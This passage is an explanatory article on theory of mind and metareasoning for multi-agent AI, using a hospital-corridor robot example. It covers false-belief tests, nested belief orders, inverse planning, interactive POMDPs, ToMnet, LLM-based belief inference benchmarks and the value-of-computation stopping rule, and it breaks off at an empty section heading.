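# Theory of mind and metareasoning in multi-agent AI systems: what they require, how they are trained and how they are measured

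## What are theory of mind and metareasoning?

Theory of mind is the capacity to infer what another agent believes, knows, wants and intends, and to predict its behaviour from that. Metareasoning is the capacity to monitor one's own reasoning and control it by deciding which computation to run, how long to run it, and when to stop and act. Here, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a chimpanzee, a robot or a program that plays a game. Research on theory of mind began with apes and children. Metareasoning is mainly a term from artificial intelligence, where programs have to make decisions with limited time and computing power. Psychologists who study the same thing in people usually call it metacognition.

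Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, meet head-on in a hospital corridor. They can pass only if one keeps to the north wall and the other to the south, and they have no radio link. Within the last minute, robot A saw a porter wheel a trolley away from the south wall. Robot B was behind a fire door at the time, so its map still shows the trolley there.

If A reasons only from the corridor as it is, both sides are clear and B could take either. If A also works out what B's map must contain, it can predict that B will keep north to avoid a trolley that is no longer there, so A should go south. That inference is theory of mind. (A robot's "belief" can simply be the contents of its map.) But A could go on reasoning while the gap between them closes, because B may have noticed A slowing down and may now expect A to give way, and so on. Metareasoning is how A decides to stop reasoning and move,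 or decides that B's map doesn't matter because B is already turning.

### From a chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on chimpanzees. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them yield predictions about behaviour.

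Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a caged man trying to get bananas that were overhead, outside the bars, behind a box, or behind a box weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer paused each tape at the end, handed Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room while she chose. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff interpreted this to mean that Sarah thought the man wanted the bananas and knew how to reach them. They admitted that this experiment alone could not settle the matter, because Sarah had climbed and reached for things all her life and might simply have completed a familiar sequence.

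The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators pointed to a more general difficulty, which Bloom and German (2000) explain with an example in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. If a hungry person is searching for food and there is chocolate in the basket, an observer who knows where the chocolate is will predict that the person will look there. The observer can make this prediction from the chocolate's location alone, without any idea of belief. Reasoning from the chocolate's location and reasoning from the person's belief give different predictions only when that belief is false.

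The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into a test for children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) simplified it in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* so that autistic children could take it too, and their version, the Sally-Anne task, became the standard one. In the task, Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves the chocolate to a box while Sally is away. The child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

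The right answer is the basket. To reach it, a child has to notice that Sally was away when the chocolate was moved and conclude that she still believes it is in the basket. The child must then keep that belief separate from their own knowledge of where the chocolate is, and combine it with Sally's wish for the chocolate. A child who considers only where the chocolate really is will point to the box. Four-year-olds tend to say the basket, while younger children tend to say the box. Robot A has the same problem, with a trolley in place of the chocolate.

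Bloom and German think psychologists have relied too heavily on this task. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task about an outdated photograph, which doesn't involve beliefs, so they may fail the Sally task because they find it hard in general to ignore how things are now. Even two-year-olds show some grasp of other minds in their behaviour. When they want a toy from a high shelf, they are more likely to name it and point to it if their parent was out of the room when it was put there. Bloom and German therefore think failing the task is weak evidence that a child lacks theory of mind, though a success by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be an important finding.

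The classic design has another limitation, which matters more for robots than for children. As *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) points out, the child is an uninvolved observer. Sally never responds to the child, and the child has nothing to gain or lose by her choice. A and B, however, are both moving, and each one's choice changes what the other should do.

### Orders of theory of mind

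When two parties can think about each other, their beliefs can nest, so that one has beliefs about what the other believes. Premack and Woodruff gave the example "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", and estimated that people become uncomfortable at about four such steps.

AI researchers usually count this nesting in orders. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of order 0 as one that treats its partner as part of the environment. An agent of order 1 assumes that its partner is of order 0, predicts the partner's action and picks the action that best fits that prediction. An agent of order 2 assumes that its partner is of order 1, and so on. We can see the effect of these orders in the corridor if we leave out the trolley and assume that the floor is smoother along the north wall, so that either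 robot would go north if it were alone.

| Order of the robot | What it assumes about the other robot | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | North |
| 1 | The other is of order 0 and will go north | South |
| 2 | The other is of order 1 and will go south | North |

Two robots of order 0 block each other at the north wall. Two robots of order 1 both make way and block each other at the south wall instead. Mu and colleagues describe the same problem with two drivers who swerve to the same side of a narrow road. A robot of order 1 gets past a partner of order 0 or 2. Thinking one step further helps only if the partner thinks the way the robot assumes.

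Hayashi warns in a Japanese review of research on nested beliefs that researchers count the orders of belief differently. Perner and Wimmer's 1985 scheme counts only the mental states that a person attributes. "The ice-cream van is in the park" is zero-order, "Mary thinks the van is in the park" is first-order, and "John thinks that Mary thinks the van is in the park" is second-order. This scheme matches the table and makes Sally-Anne a first-order task.

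### Metareasoning in three layers

A common picture of an intelligent agent is a loop in which the agent perceives the world, reasons about what to do, acts, and perceives the result. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, added a second loop above this one, giving three levels. The ground level, at the bottom, is the environment and the agent's actions in it. The object level is the reasoning that chooses those actions. The meta-level, at the top, treats the object level roughly as the object level treats the world. It gathers information about the reasoning (monitoring) and changes how the reasoning proceeds (control).

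*Theory of Mind and Metareasoning for Artificial Intelligence* (Zaroukian, 2022), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses a burglar alarm as an example of metareasoning. The sensors and the siren belong to the ground level. At the object level, a rule sets off the siren when the sensors register two movements within ten seconds. A meta-level process reasons about that rule. If the siren goes off so often that it drains the battery, the process can replace the rule with a stricter one that requires three movements.

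The most basic decision for the meta-level is whether to act now or keep thinking. The choice is clearest with an "anytime" planner, a program that always has a usable plan and improves it for as long as it runs. The meta-level compares the improvement it expects from further planning with the loss from delay. For a single further computation, the difference between the two is called the value of computation. If A plans for another half-second, it might find a smoother path past B, but B will also be half a second closer.

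To make such choices well, the meta-level needs a record of how earlier ones turned out. Cox and Raja consider this monitoring the less studied side of metareasoning. A simple system keeps statistics on how each reasoning method has performed. A more elaborate one stores a trace of its reasoning steps, so that after a failure it can look for the step that went wrong. Metareasoning itself takes time and computing power, and Zaroukian notes that designers often settle as much of it as they can before the system goes into use.

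When several agents work together, their schedules for thinking also have to match. If one agent sets aside a long time for negotiation and its partner sets aside almost none, the first will waste its time. Cox and Raja use this example in *Metareasoning*, the book that grew out of their 2008 manifesto, to argue that agents should coordinate when they deliberate and what they deliberate about, as well as what they do. They also concede that researchers have never agreed on a definition of metareasoning. The three layers are a convenient common framework, but some work called metareasoning fits it loosely.

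### How the two relate

Both capacities are "thinking about thinking", and in that broad sense Zaroukian accepts theory of mind as a form of metareasoning. But a metareasoning process can inspect and control the object level, while an agent that uses theory of mind sees only what happens at the ground level and must infer the reasoning that produced it.

A can check how long its own planner has been running, see which routes the planner has rejected, and switch it off. It can only infer what B's planner is doing from how B moves. If B turns towards the north wall, it might be using an out-of-date map, following a traffic rule, or making a delivery to a door on that side, and A should predict B's next move differently in each case. A also can't directly stop B from planning for too long. It can move first or flash a light, but B decides how to respond.

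Theory of mind and metareasoning overlap somewhat. Premack and Woodruff's definition of theory of mind includes the mental states that an individual imputes to itself. Zaroukian describes engineered teams whose members communicate at the meta-level or leave metareasoning to one central agent. In such teams, one agent can learn about another's reasoning without having to guess.

A single agent can also use metareasoning to decide whether to use theory of mind at all, since working out somebody else's beliefs takes time and effort. People seem not to bother most of the time. van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, imagine an office worker whose colleague asks them to open a window. The worker gets up out of habit, and starts to wonder about the colleague's motives only after noticing that the colleague sits closer to the window.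 Zaroukian cites experiments in which researchers prompted people at random moments of the day. They found that people were rarely thinking about anyone's mental states, and did so less often during a social interaction than when alone. This suggests that a robot could follow a simple default, such as "keep right", and think harder when another robot does something odd.

### A capability or an inner model?

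People who agree on all of the above can still disagree about what it takes to have a theory of mind. Van der Meulen and colleagues give the example of a person who holds a door for a colleague. The person may have considered what the colleague wants, or may always hold doors. An observer cannot tell which, although only the first case involves theory of mind as a mechanism.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define theory of mind by behaviour: whether an agent predicts others correctly (literal theory of mind) and whether it responds well to what they do (functional theory of mind). They see no reason to require an explicit model of the other's mind because, at least in reinforcement learning, an agent without such a model could produce any behaviour it can produce with one. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, makes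 the model part of the definition. He defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a mapping from agents to models, where each model takes in a situation and returns "insights" about the agent's intention, likely next decision and emotional state. Penn and Povinelli's definition, quoted in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, falls somewhere between these two. It requires a system to postulate unobservable inner states that influence behaviour, "whether theory-like or not".

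In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) think that much of the dispute over whether language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, have theory of mind comes from confusing two questions. One is whether a model gives the answers people give, and the other is whether it arrives at them in the same way. They draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching the dot is taken as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test without recognising itself, and its success would be no reason to think that children pass in the same way.

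Riemer and colleagues are right that, in principle, a big enough table of corridor encounters could match anything that an explicit model of B would do. But this doesn't settle how a given agent will behave in an encounter that the table leaves out, which is where an inner model is supposed to help. Premack and Woodruff thought that associations work well enough in familiar situations and that animals rely on theories in new ones. Cuzzolin likewise expects the benefit to show in rare cases, but admits that it is an open question how a model built from past observation can go beyond it. An agent's performance in situations unlike those it learned from is therefore much better evidence of an inner model than its performance in familiar ones.

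### The vocabulary of learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores the results of its actions. A delivery robot might gain ten points for a delivery and lose one for every second of delay. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time.

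In most settings of interest, each agent sees only part of the state of the world, as B does in the fire door example. This is called partial observability. If every agent saw everything, false beliefs like B's would rarely arise.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents while they act in the same environment. The best policy for A now depends on B's policy, and B's policy keeps changing because B is learning as well. The orders of theory of mind can be written in these terms. Let $Q(s, b, a)$ be the total reward that A can expect if, in state $s$, B takes action $b$ and A takes action $a$. In Mu and colleagues' definition, A's policy at any order $k$ above 0 is

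$$\pi_A^{(k)}(s) = \arg\max_a \; Q\big(s,\; \pi_B^{(k-1)}(s),\; a\big)$$

A works out what B would do if B reasoned one order lower than A, and then takes the action that gives the highest reward in combination with B's. The recursion ends at order 0, where the agent maximises its expected reward without predicting what its partner will do.

Agents often learn through self-play, in which they play against or alongside current or earlier copies of themselves. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite chess and Go programs trained this way as evidence that strong play against an opponent does not require explicit theory of mind.

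A language-model agent instead gets its policy from a language model. Software describes the situation in words, the model writes what to do, and a controller translates the answer into a command that the robot or game can execute. Most of these agents also have a memory of earlier events. Because the model has already learned from a vast amount of text, it can often attempt a task without being trained on that task. Designers can also add a scaffold, meaning prompts or code that impose a procedure on the model's reasoning. For instance, Mu and colleagues' agents first have the model predict the partner's next action, then give it that prediction when it chooses its own action.

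## How can an agent work out what another agent believes and wants?

In the hospital corridor, robot A could predict robot B's move because it already knew that B had been behind a fire door when the porter moved the trolley. Usually an agent knows less, and has to infer another agent's goal and belief from its movements. The main methods differ in where the observer gets its expectations about how agents behave. A designer can write them as a planning program, a neural network can learn them from many examples, or a language model can supply them from its training text.

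### Inverse planning

A planner starts from a goal and a belief and produces actions. In inverse planning, an observer sees the actions and infers which goals and beliefs would have led a sensible planner to produce them. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as an account of how people understand each other's actions. According to Cuzzolin, the Bayesian approach is still the mainstream way to handle uncertainty about other minds.

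The observer first gives each possible goal $g$ and initial belief $b_0$ a prior probability. It then watches the agent take actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ while the world passes through states $s_0, \dots, s_T$, and applies Bayes' rule. In a form close to the one in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the result is

$$P(g, b_{0:T} \mid a_{1:T}, s_{0:T}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,P(b_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid b_{t-1}, g)\;P(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, s_t)$$

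The left side is the posterior, the probability of a goal and a series of beliefs once the observer has seen the actions. The last factor describes how the agent's belief changes with what it can see. The factor for the actions comes from the planner:

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C_g(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\, C_g(b,a')}}$$

Here $C_g(b,a)$ is the lowest cost of any plan that starts with action $a$ and reaches $g$, given the agent's beliefs $b$. $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks low-cost plans. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and at very high values it almost never makes a mistake. Researchers call an agent between these extremes "noisily rational".

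Suppose B stands at a junction with the pharmacy to the left and the laundry to the right, and A gives each destination a prior of 0.5. A step in the wrong direction costs B two extra steps, one out and one back. With $\beta$ at about 0.7, B steps towards its true destination with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. If A now sees B take two steps to the left, then

$$P(\text{pharmacy}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.32}{0.34} \approx 0.94$$

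Each step multiplies the odds by four. If A thinks B is sloppier and uses 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the same two steps raise the pharmacy's probability only to 0.69.

### Why a detour has two explanations

The calculation gets harder when beliefs can differ from the facts. Suppose a short and a long corridor both lead to the pharmacy, and the long one also passes a linen store that B seldom visits. The short corridor is clear, but A sees B turn into the long one.

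B may be heading for the linen store, or it may be heading for the pharmacy and falsely believe that the short corridor is blocked. Suppose A assigns a prior of 0.1 to the linen store being B's goal and 0.1 to B holding the false belief, and treats the two as independent.

| B's goal | B's belief about the short corridor | Prior | Chance of taking the long corridor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
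| Pharmacy | Clear | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Pharmacy | Blocked | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Linen store | Clear | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Linen store | Blocked | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The unusual goal and the false belief end up equally probable, because both predict the detour equally well and A started with the same prior for each. More careful calculation won't separate them. A needs either to see more of B's behaviour, such as B rolling past the linen store without stopping, or to know what B could have seen. If A knows that the short corridor was blocked when B last looked, and so raises the prior for the false belief to 0.8, the probability that B wants the pharmacy and has a false belief rises to 0.87.

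An observer that cannot represent false beliefs has to drop both "blocked" rows. It would then give the linen store a probability of 0.68, attributing an odd goal to an agent that had made a mistake.

### The food trucks

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people reason like this. Participants watched a small triangle, representing a hungry student, move around a map with two parking spots for food trucks. In one scenario, the student sees a Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck in the far spot, and turns back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although there is none in the scene.

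The model behind the study treats the student as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts on incomplete information. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities from what it observes, and picks the action with the best expected result. The model then inverts this description with Bayes' rule, as above.

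In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 scenarios. In the second, participants knew the student's order of preference but could not see the food carts, and had to infer from his path where each cart stood. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two cut-down versions and with a rule that used only cues from the motion, such as "he walked towards it". The table gives the correlation of each with people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

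| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student's beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The rule based on motion cues did as well as the full model on beliefs, but it had ten weights fitted to the ratings in the first experiment. In the second experiment it had 48 fitted weights and still fell well behind the full model. I take the second experiment to be the stronger evidence, since nobody had designed the full model for that task.

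 It did not need new parts to handle it.

The triangle had no real beliefs or desires, so these correlations measure the model's agreement with people. They can't show how often the people or the model would be right about a real student. Baker and colleagues also don't claim that people run this algorithm in their heads. Exact planning under partial observability quickly requires too much computation, and they suggest that people may take a shortcut, such as settling on the desires first and then working out the beliefs.

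### Interactive POMDPs

When two agents share a space, each may have beliefs about the other, and a model of either agent has to include those beliefs. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in a journal in 2005) does this by adding the other agent to the state of the world. The resulting model is called an interactive POMDP.

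Their example is the tiger game. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1, and the player hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the player assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being there. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected value of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, which is worse than the penalty of 1 for listening again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.97 and makes the right-hand door worth opening.

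In the two-player version, the game places the tiger at random again whenever either player opens a door, so growls heard before then no longer help locate it. The first player therefore needs to know whether the second has opened a door, which depends on what the second has heard. The first player can listen for a creaking door, a clue that is 90% accurate. An ordinary POMDP can include the second player only as noise, for example as a fixed 10% chance per turn that each door opens, so the first player can never learn anything about the second. In an interactive POMDP, the first player assigns a probability to each combination of a tiger location and a model of the second player.

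*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines these nested states compactly. For agent $i$ facing agent $j$,

$$IS_{i,0} = S, \qquad IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,\,l-1} \quad (l \ge 1)$$

where $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_{j,l-1}$ is the set of possible models of $j$ one level down. Level 0 corresponds to order 0 of theory of mind, level 1 to order 1, and so on. Mu and colleagues' agents assume that the partner reasons exactly one order lower. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's agents can instead spread their probability over several models at all the lower levels, and revise it as they watch.

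Each revision takes a lot of computation. For every candidate model of $j$, agent $i$ has to predict what $j$ would do, what $j$ would then observe, and how $j$ would change its own beliefs. To predict what $j$ would do, $i$ must solve $j$'s planning problem, which contains models of $i$ if the nesting goes deeper. With $M$ models at each level, solving the problem at level $l$ means solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. If $M$ is 10, that is about ten POMDPs at level 1, a hundred at level 2 and a thousand at level 3, and even one POMDP is hard to solve.

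Even in principle, an agent can't nest models of other agents without limit. An agent that modelled everything would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting contradiction to the halting problem, in which no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Any real agent has to stop nesting at some level, and can then fail to predict an opponent who reasons one level deeper.

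*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation by having the observer plan as though the other agent could see the whole state of the world. The time needed then grows only polynomially. This works well when the other agent has good sensors. In the corridor, though, it would ignore the one fact that mattered, which was that B's map was out of date.

### ToMnet

All of the methods above need a planner written by a designer. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) asked whether a neural network could learn to predict other agents without a hand-written planner. Their system, ToMnet, is now mainly of historical interest, but later work keeps returning to its design.

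ToMnet has three parts. The character network compresses recordings of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes what the agent is like. The mental-state network does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The prediction network combines both outputs with the current state of the world to predict the agent's next move, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit.

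Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on populations of agents in small grid worlds so that it would learn to model a new agent quickly. One experiment used three "species": blind agents, agents that saw the squares around them but had no memory, and agents with both sight and memory. ToMnet learned from 120 agents and was then tested on predicting the behavior of 120 new ones. From a few past episodes, it could tell the species apart, and it predicted that blind agents would carry on until they hit a wall. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

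The false-belief test adapts the Sally-Anne test to the grid. An agent sees its favourite object, then walks away to reach a subgoal. Before it turns back, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent sees only a five-by-five window of squares, so it misses distant swaps. ToMnet, which sees the whole grid, correctly predicted that agents would change course after a swap they could see and head back to the old location after one they couldn't. It did so even when its training episodes had contained no swaps.

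This is impressive, and ToMnet may have learned something that works like a belief. But it may instead have learned that agents return to where they last passed their favourite object unless something changes close by, which gives the same predictions on this grid. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) raises the broader worry that deep learning networks may solve theory-of-mind tasks through "shortcuts". ToMnet did not learn a sharp limit to what an agent could see, and gave distant swaps more influence than they really had, which fits the second explanation a little better.

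Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version that output the agents' beliefs directly. They needed the agents' own belief reports as training data, and they acknowledge that an observer in the real world would rarely have these.

### Language models that propose explanations

Classical inverse planning requires someone to list the possible goals and beliefs in advance. This is easy with three food trucks but impractical in an ordinary kitchen, where there are too many possibilities to list. Language models can generate plausible candidates for almost any situation, so recent systems use a model to propose explanations and Bayes' rule to weigh them.

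*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole procedure. The language model first extracts from a story what happened and who did what. It then proposes which hidden variables matter (a goal, a belief, an observation), suggests a few values for each, and estimates the probabilities that link them. The program discards the unlikely values and combines the rest into a posterior. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model likewise estimates the probability of each action given each goal and belief.

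AutoToM also decides how elaborate its explanation should be. It scores each candidate model $M$ of the agent by

$$U(M, q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha\,|M|$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the answer to question $q$ given the observations $X$, $|M|$ is the number of hidden variables, and $\alpha$ is a price per variable. In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey nibbles them behind her back, and she starts arranging the bouquet. The first model leaves out what Kavya does and wants, and gives a probability of 0.5 that she thinks the roses are fresh. Its entropy is 0.693 and its variables cost 0.04, for a score of −0.733. AutoToM therefore adds her action and her goal, because somebody who wants a beautiful bouquet would hardly use roses she knew to be damaged. This is a small piece of metareasoning: the program pays for more modelling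 only while the answer gets clearer.

AutoToM, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model, averaged 82% across five sets of test questions, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone and 74% for the best reasoning model that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its confidence also matched people's ratings more closely on the food-truck task, with correlations of 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, compared with 0.30 and 0.04 for GPT-4o.

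The third experiment is more relevant to agents that have to act. A helper watched another agent do chores in a simulated home, guessed its goal and helped it. With AutoToM's guesses, the pair finished 27.7% faster than the other agent would have alone. With GPT-4o's guesses, they finished 6.8% faster, barely better than the 6.3% from goals picked at random. Zhang and colleagues left reasoning models out of this comparison because those models needed more than a minute per step.

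Language models have improved a great deal since then. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoToM with a successor, PIP-ToM, and with the newer GPT-5.4. Two of the tests, MuMA-ToM and MMToM-QA, use scenes from a simulated household, and Hi-ToM uses stories with nested beliefs.

| Percentage correct | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
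| GPT-4o alone | 63.6 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 81.4 | 83.0 | 72.5 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 92.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 85.4 | 73.8 | 87.0 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

GPT-5.4 on its own beats AutoToM with the older model on two of the three tests. The exception is MMToM-QA, where GPT-5.4 answered 98% of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 50% of those about goals, which is chance level because each question had two options. Inverse planning is designed to infer goals from a sequence of actions, and PIP-ToM raised accuracy on the goal questions to 91%.

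PIP-ToM's main addition is a separate store for each character, containing only what that character saw, heard or did. It also records the source of each entry, because hearing someone say that a magazine is in the cabinet is better evidence of what they said than of where the magazine is.

To test this part, Liao and colleagues took 50 stories in which an object moves and wrote four versions of each, varying which of two places the object went to and whether the character saw the move. A method got credit for a story only if it named the character's belief correctly in all four versions. With GPT-4o as the language model throughout, PIP-ToM got credit for 96% of the stories, AutoToM for 18% and GPT-4o alone for 6%. All three almost always identified the object's real location correctly. When Liao and colleagues removed the separate stores, PIP-ToM fell to 12%, and whenever it got the character's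 belief about an unseen move wrong, it named the object's true location, which is the same error three-year-olds make about Sally. Bayes' rule can't correct this error, because it is already in the probabilities that the language model supplies.

The extra care takes more computation. PIP-ToM with GPT-4o used about 23,000 tokens (word fragments) per Hi-ToM question, nearly twice as many as AutoToM. A robot that has a few seconds to get past another in a corridor would not have time for that at every step.

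### What if the other agent isn't rational?

Inverse planning assumes that people choose sensible means to their ends. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) sets out the central objection to it, which is that real people have limited information, cognitive capacity and time, so an observer can't fully recover their mental states from their actions. The food-truck study depends on the same assumption. Baker and colleagues excluded five of their 78 scenarios from the analysis because no rational student would have behaved that way.

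The standard reply, that $\beta$ already allows for mistakes, is only partly convincing, because the formula treats each mistake as independent, whereas real departures from rationality often have a single lasting cause. Suppose B always turns left at junctions because of a quirk in its software. An observer using the numbers from the first example would multiply its odds by four at every left turn, so more data would soon make it almost certain of the wrong destination.

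A better reply is to include irrational agents among the hypotheses. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow for this with "subintentional models", which have no beliefs or goals. One such model picks every action with equal probability, and another follows a fixed set of internal states, like a vending machine. If B's left turns fit the quirk better than they fit any destination, the observer will favor the quirk as the explanation, but only if someone thought to include it beforehand.

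Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on examples of agents' behavior, without assuming that the agents were optimal. But its predictions still rely on new agents behaving like the ones it was trained on. When they trained it on one species of randomly acting agents and tested it on another, its predictions got worse.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a different method, called ROTE. A language model reads what an agent has done so far and writes short programs that might be producing the behaviour, such as "turn left at every junction". ROTE then weighs the programs by Bayes' rule. Each program predicts a single action, and ROTE gives that action probability $1-\epsilon$ and divides the remaining $\epsilon$ among the other possible actions. Because ROTE does not model the agent as a rational planner, it can represent a habit as easily as a plan.

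All of these replies still need a prior, whether it comes from a designer, a training population or a language model, because behaviour alone can fit two explanations equally well, as B's detour did. Giving up the planner also makes it harder to predict how B will respond to new information. If a porter tells B that the short corridor is clear, an observer that attributed the detour to a false belief can predict that B will change its route, while an observer that recorded only "takes the long corridor" will expect B to take it again.

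## How should agents decide how much to think?

In the theory of rational metareasoning, robot A should keep thinking only while the value of computation is positive, meaning that it expects the improvement in its decision to outweigh what it loses by delaying. James Matheson and I. J. Good each proposed this in 1968, Good as a way to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory between 1988 and 1991, in work including *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

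### The value of a computation

Suppose A has to take a blood sample to the laboratory. Taking the main corridor is worth 10 to A, after subtracting the time it takes from the reward. Taking the service lift is worth 9 on average, because the lift is often busy. A could pause and work out from the ward timetable whether the lift will be free. There is a 0.25 chance that A will find the lift is worth 14. Otherwise, A will find it is worth about 7.3, which keeps the average at 9.

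If A doesn't think, it takes the corridor and gets 10. If it thinks first, it takes the lift a quarter of the time and the corridor otherwise, so its expected payoff is $0.25 \times 14 + 0.75 \times 10 = 11$. Thinking therefore improves the decision by 1 on average. If the thinking itself takes 0.6 off the payoff, A is still 0.4 better off. If it takes off 1.2, A is 0.2 worse off and should set off at once.

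To write this generally, let $b$ stand for A's current beliefs, $\mu_i(b)$ for the value A expects from action $i$ given those beliefs, and $b'$ for its beliefs after computation $c$. The value of one more computation is then

$$\text{VOC}_1(c, b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\big[\max_i \mu_i(b')\big] - \max_i \mu_i(b) - \text{cost}(c)$$

In the example, the first term is 11 and the second is 10. A computation is worth nothing unless it could change what A does. If checking the timetable could raise the lift's value to 9.9 at most, A would take the corridor whatever it found out, so the check would waste time.

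The penalty for thinking longer can change while the agent thinks. Another half second matters little to A when B is ten metres away, but a lot when B is one metre away. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's stopping rule to agents that use software tools. It lets the penalty for each query grow with delay and network congestion, whereas earlier work usually kept it fixed.

### When one more computation isn't enough

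The formula above gives the value of each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald's full definition also includes what the agent gains by continuing to think optimally afterwards, minus what it loses by spending longer thinking.

To calculate this, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, treat thinking itself as a series of decisions, which they call a metalevel decision problem. Its states are the beliefs the agent might hold. Its actions are the available computations plus "stop". Each computation costs $c$ and moves the agent to new beliefs, with probabilities that follow from its present ones. Stopping ends the process and pays the expected value of whichever real action now looks best. A policy $\pi$ that runs $N$ computations before stopping is therefore worth

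$$V^{\pi}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i(b_N) - cN\big]$$

where $b_N$ stands for the agent's beliefs when it stops. The best policy stops as soon as no computation has a positive value, with all possible later computations taken into account.

A small change to the lift example shows why later computations matter. Suppose each check moves A's estimate for the lift up or down by 0.9 with equal probability. One check gives 9.9 or 8.1, and neither beats the corridor's 10, so the one-step formula gives a gain of zero and A stops. But two good results in a row would raise the estimate to 10.8. If A checks once, stops after a bad result and checks again after a good one, it reaches 10.8 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.2. It runs 1.5 checks on average, and each subtracts 0.1, for a total of 0.15. This is less than the average gain, so A should have started checking.

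Hay and colleagues proved that an agent following the one-step rule may think too little but never too much. Whenever the agent would keep computing under this rule, it would also keep computing under the best policy.

They also proved that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the original lift example, perfect information is worth 1 and the cost of a computation is 0.6, so A should average at most 1.7 computations. A single run can still go on much longer if the evidence keeps returning to a near tie.

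Programs that play Go have often used a different method, bandit algorithms, to decide which moves to simulate. These algorithms are designed for problems like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler loses money on bad pulls, so a good bandit algorithm avoids machines that look poor. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and sometimes it is more useful to simulate the move that looks worse. Bandit algorithms also have no rule for when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues' selection rules, which estimate the value of each simulation, did better than bandit rules both on simple choices and in Go.

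### Who should do the thinking?

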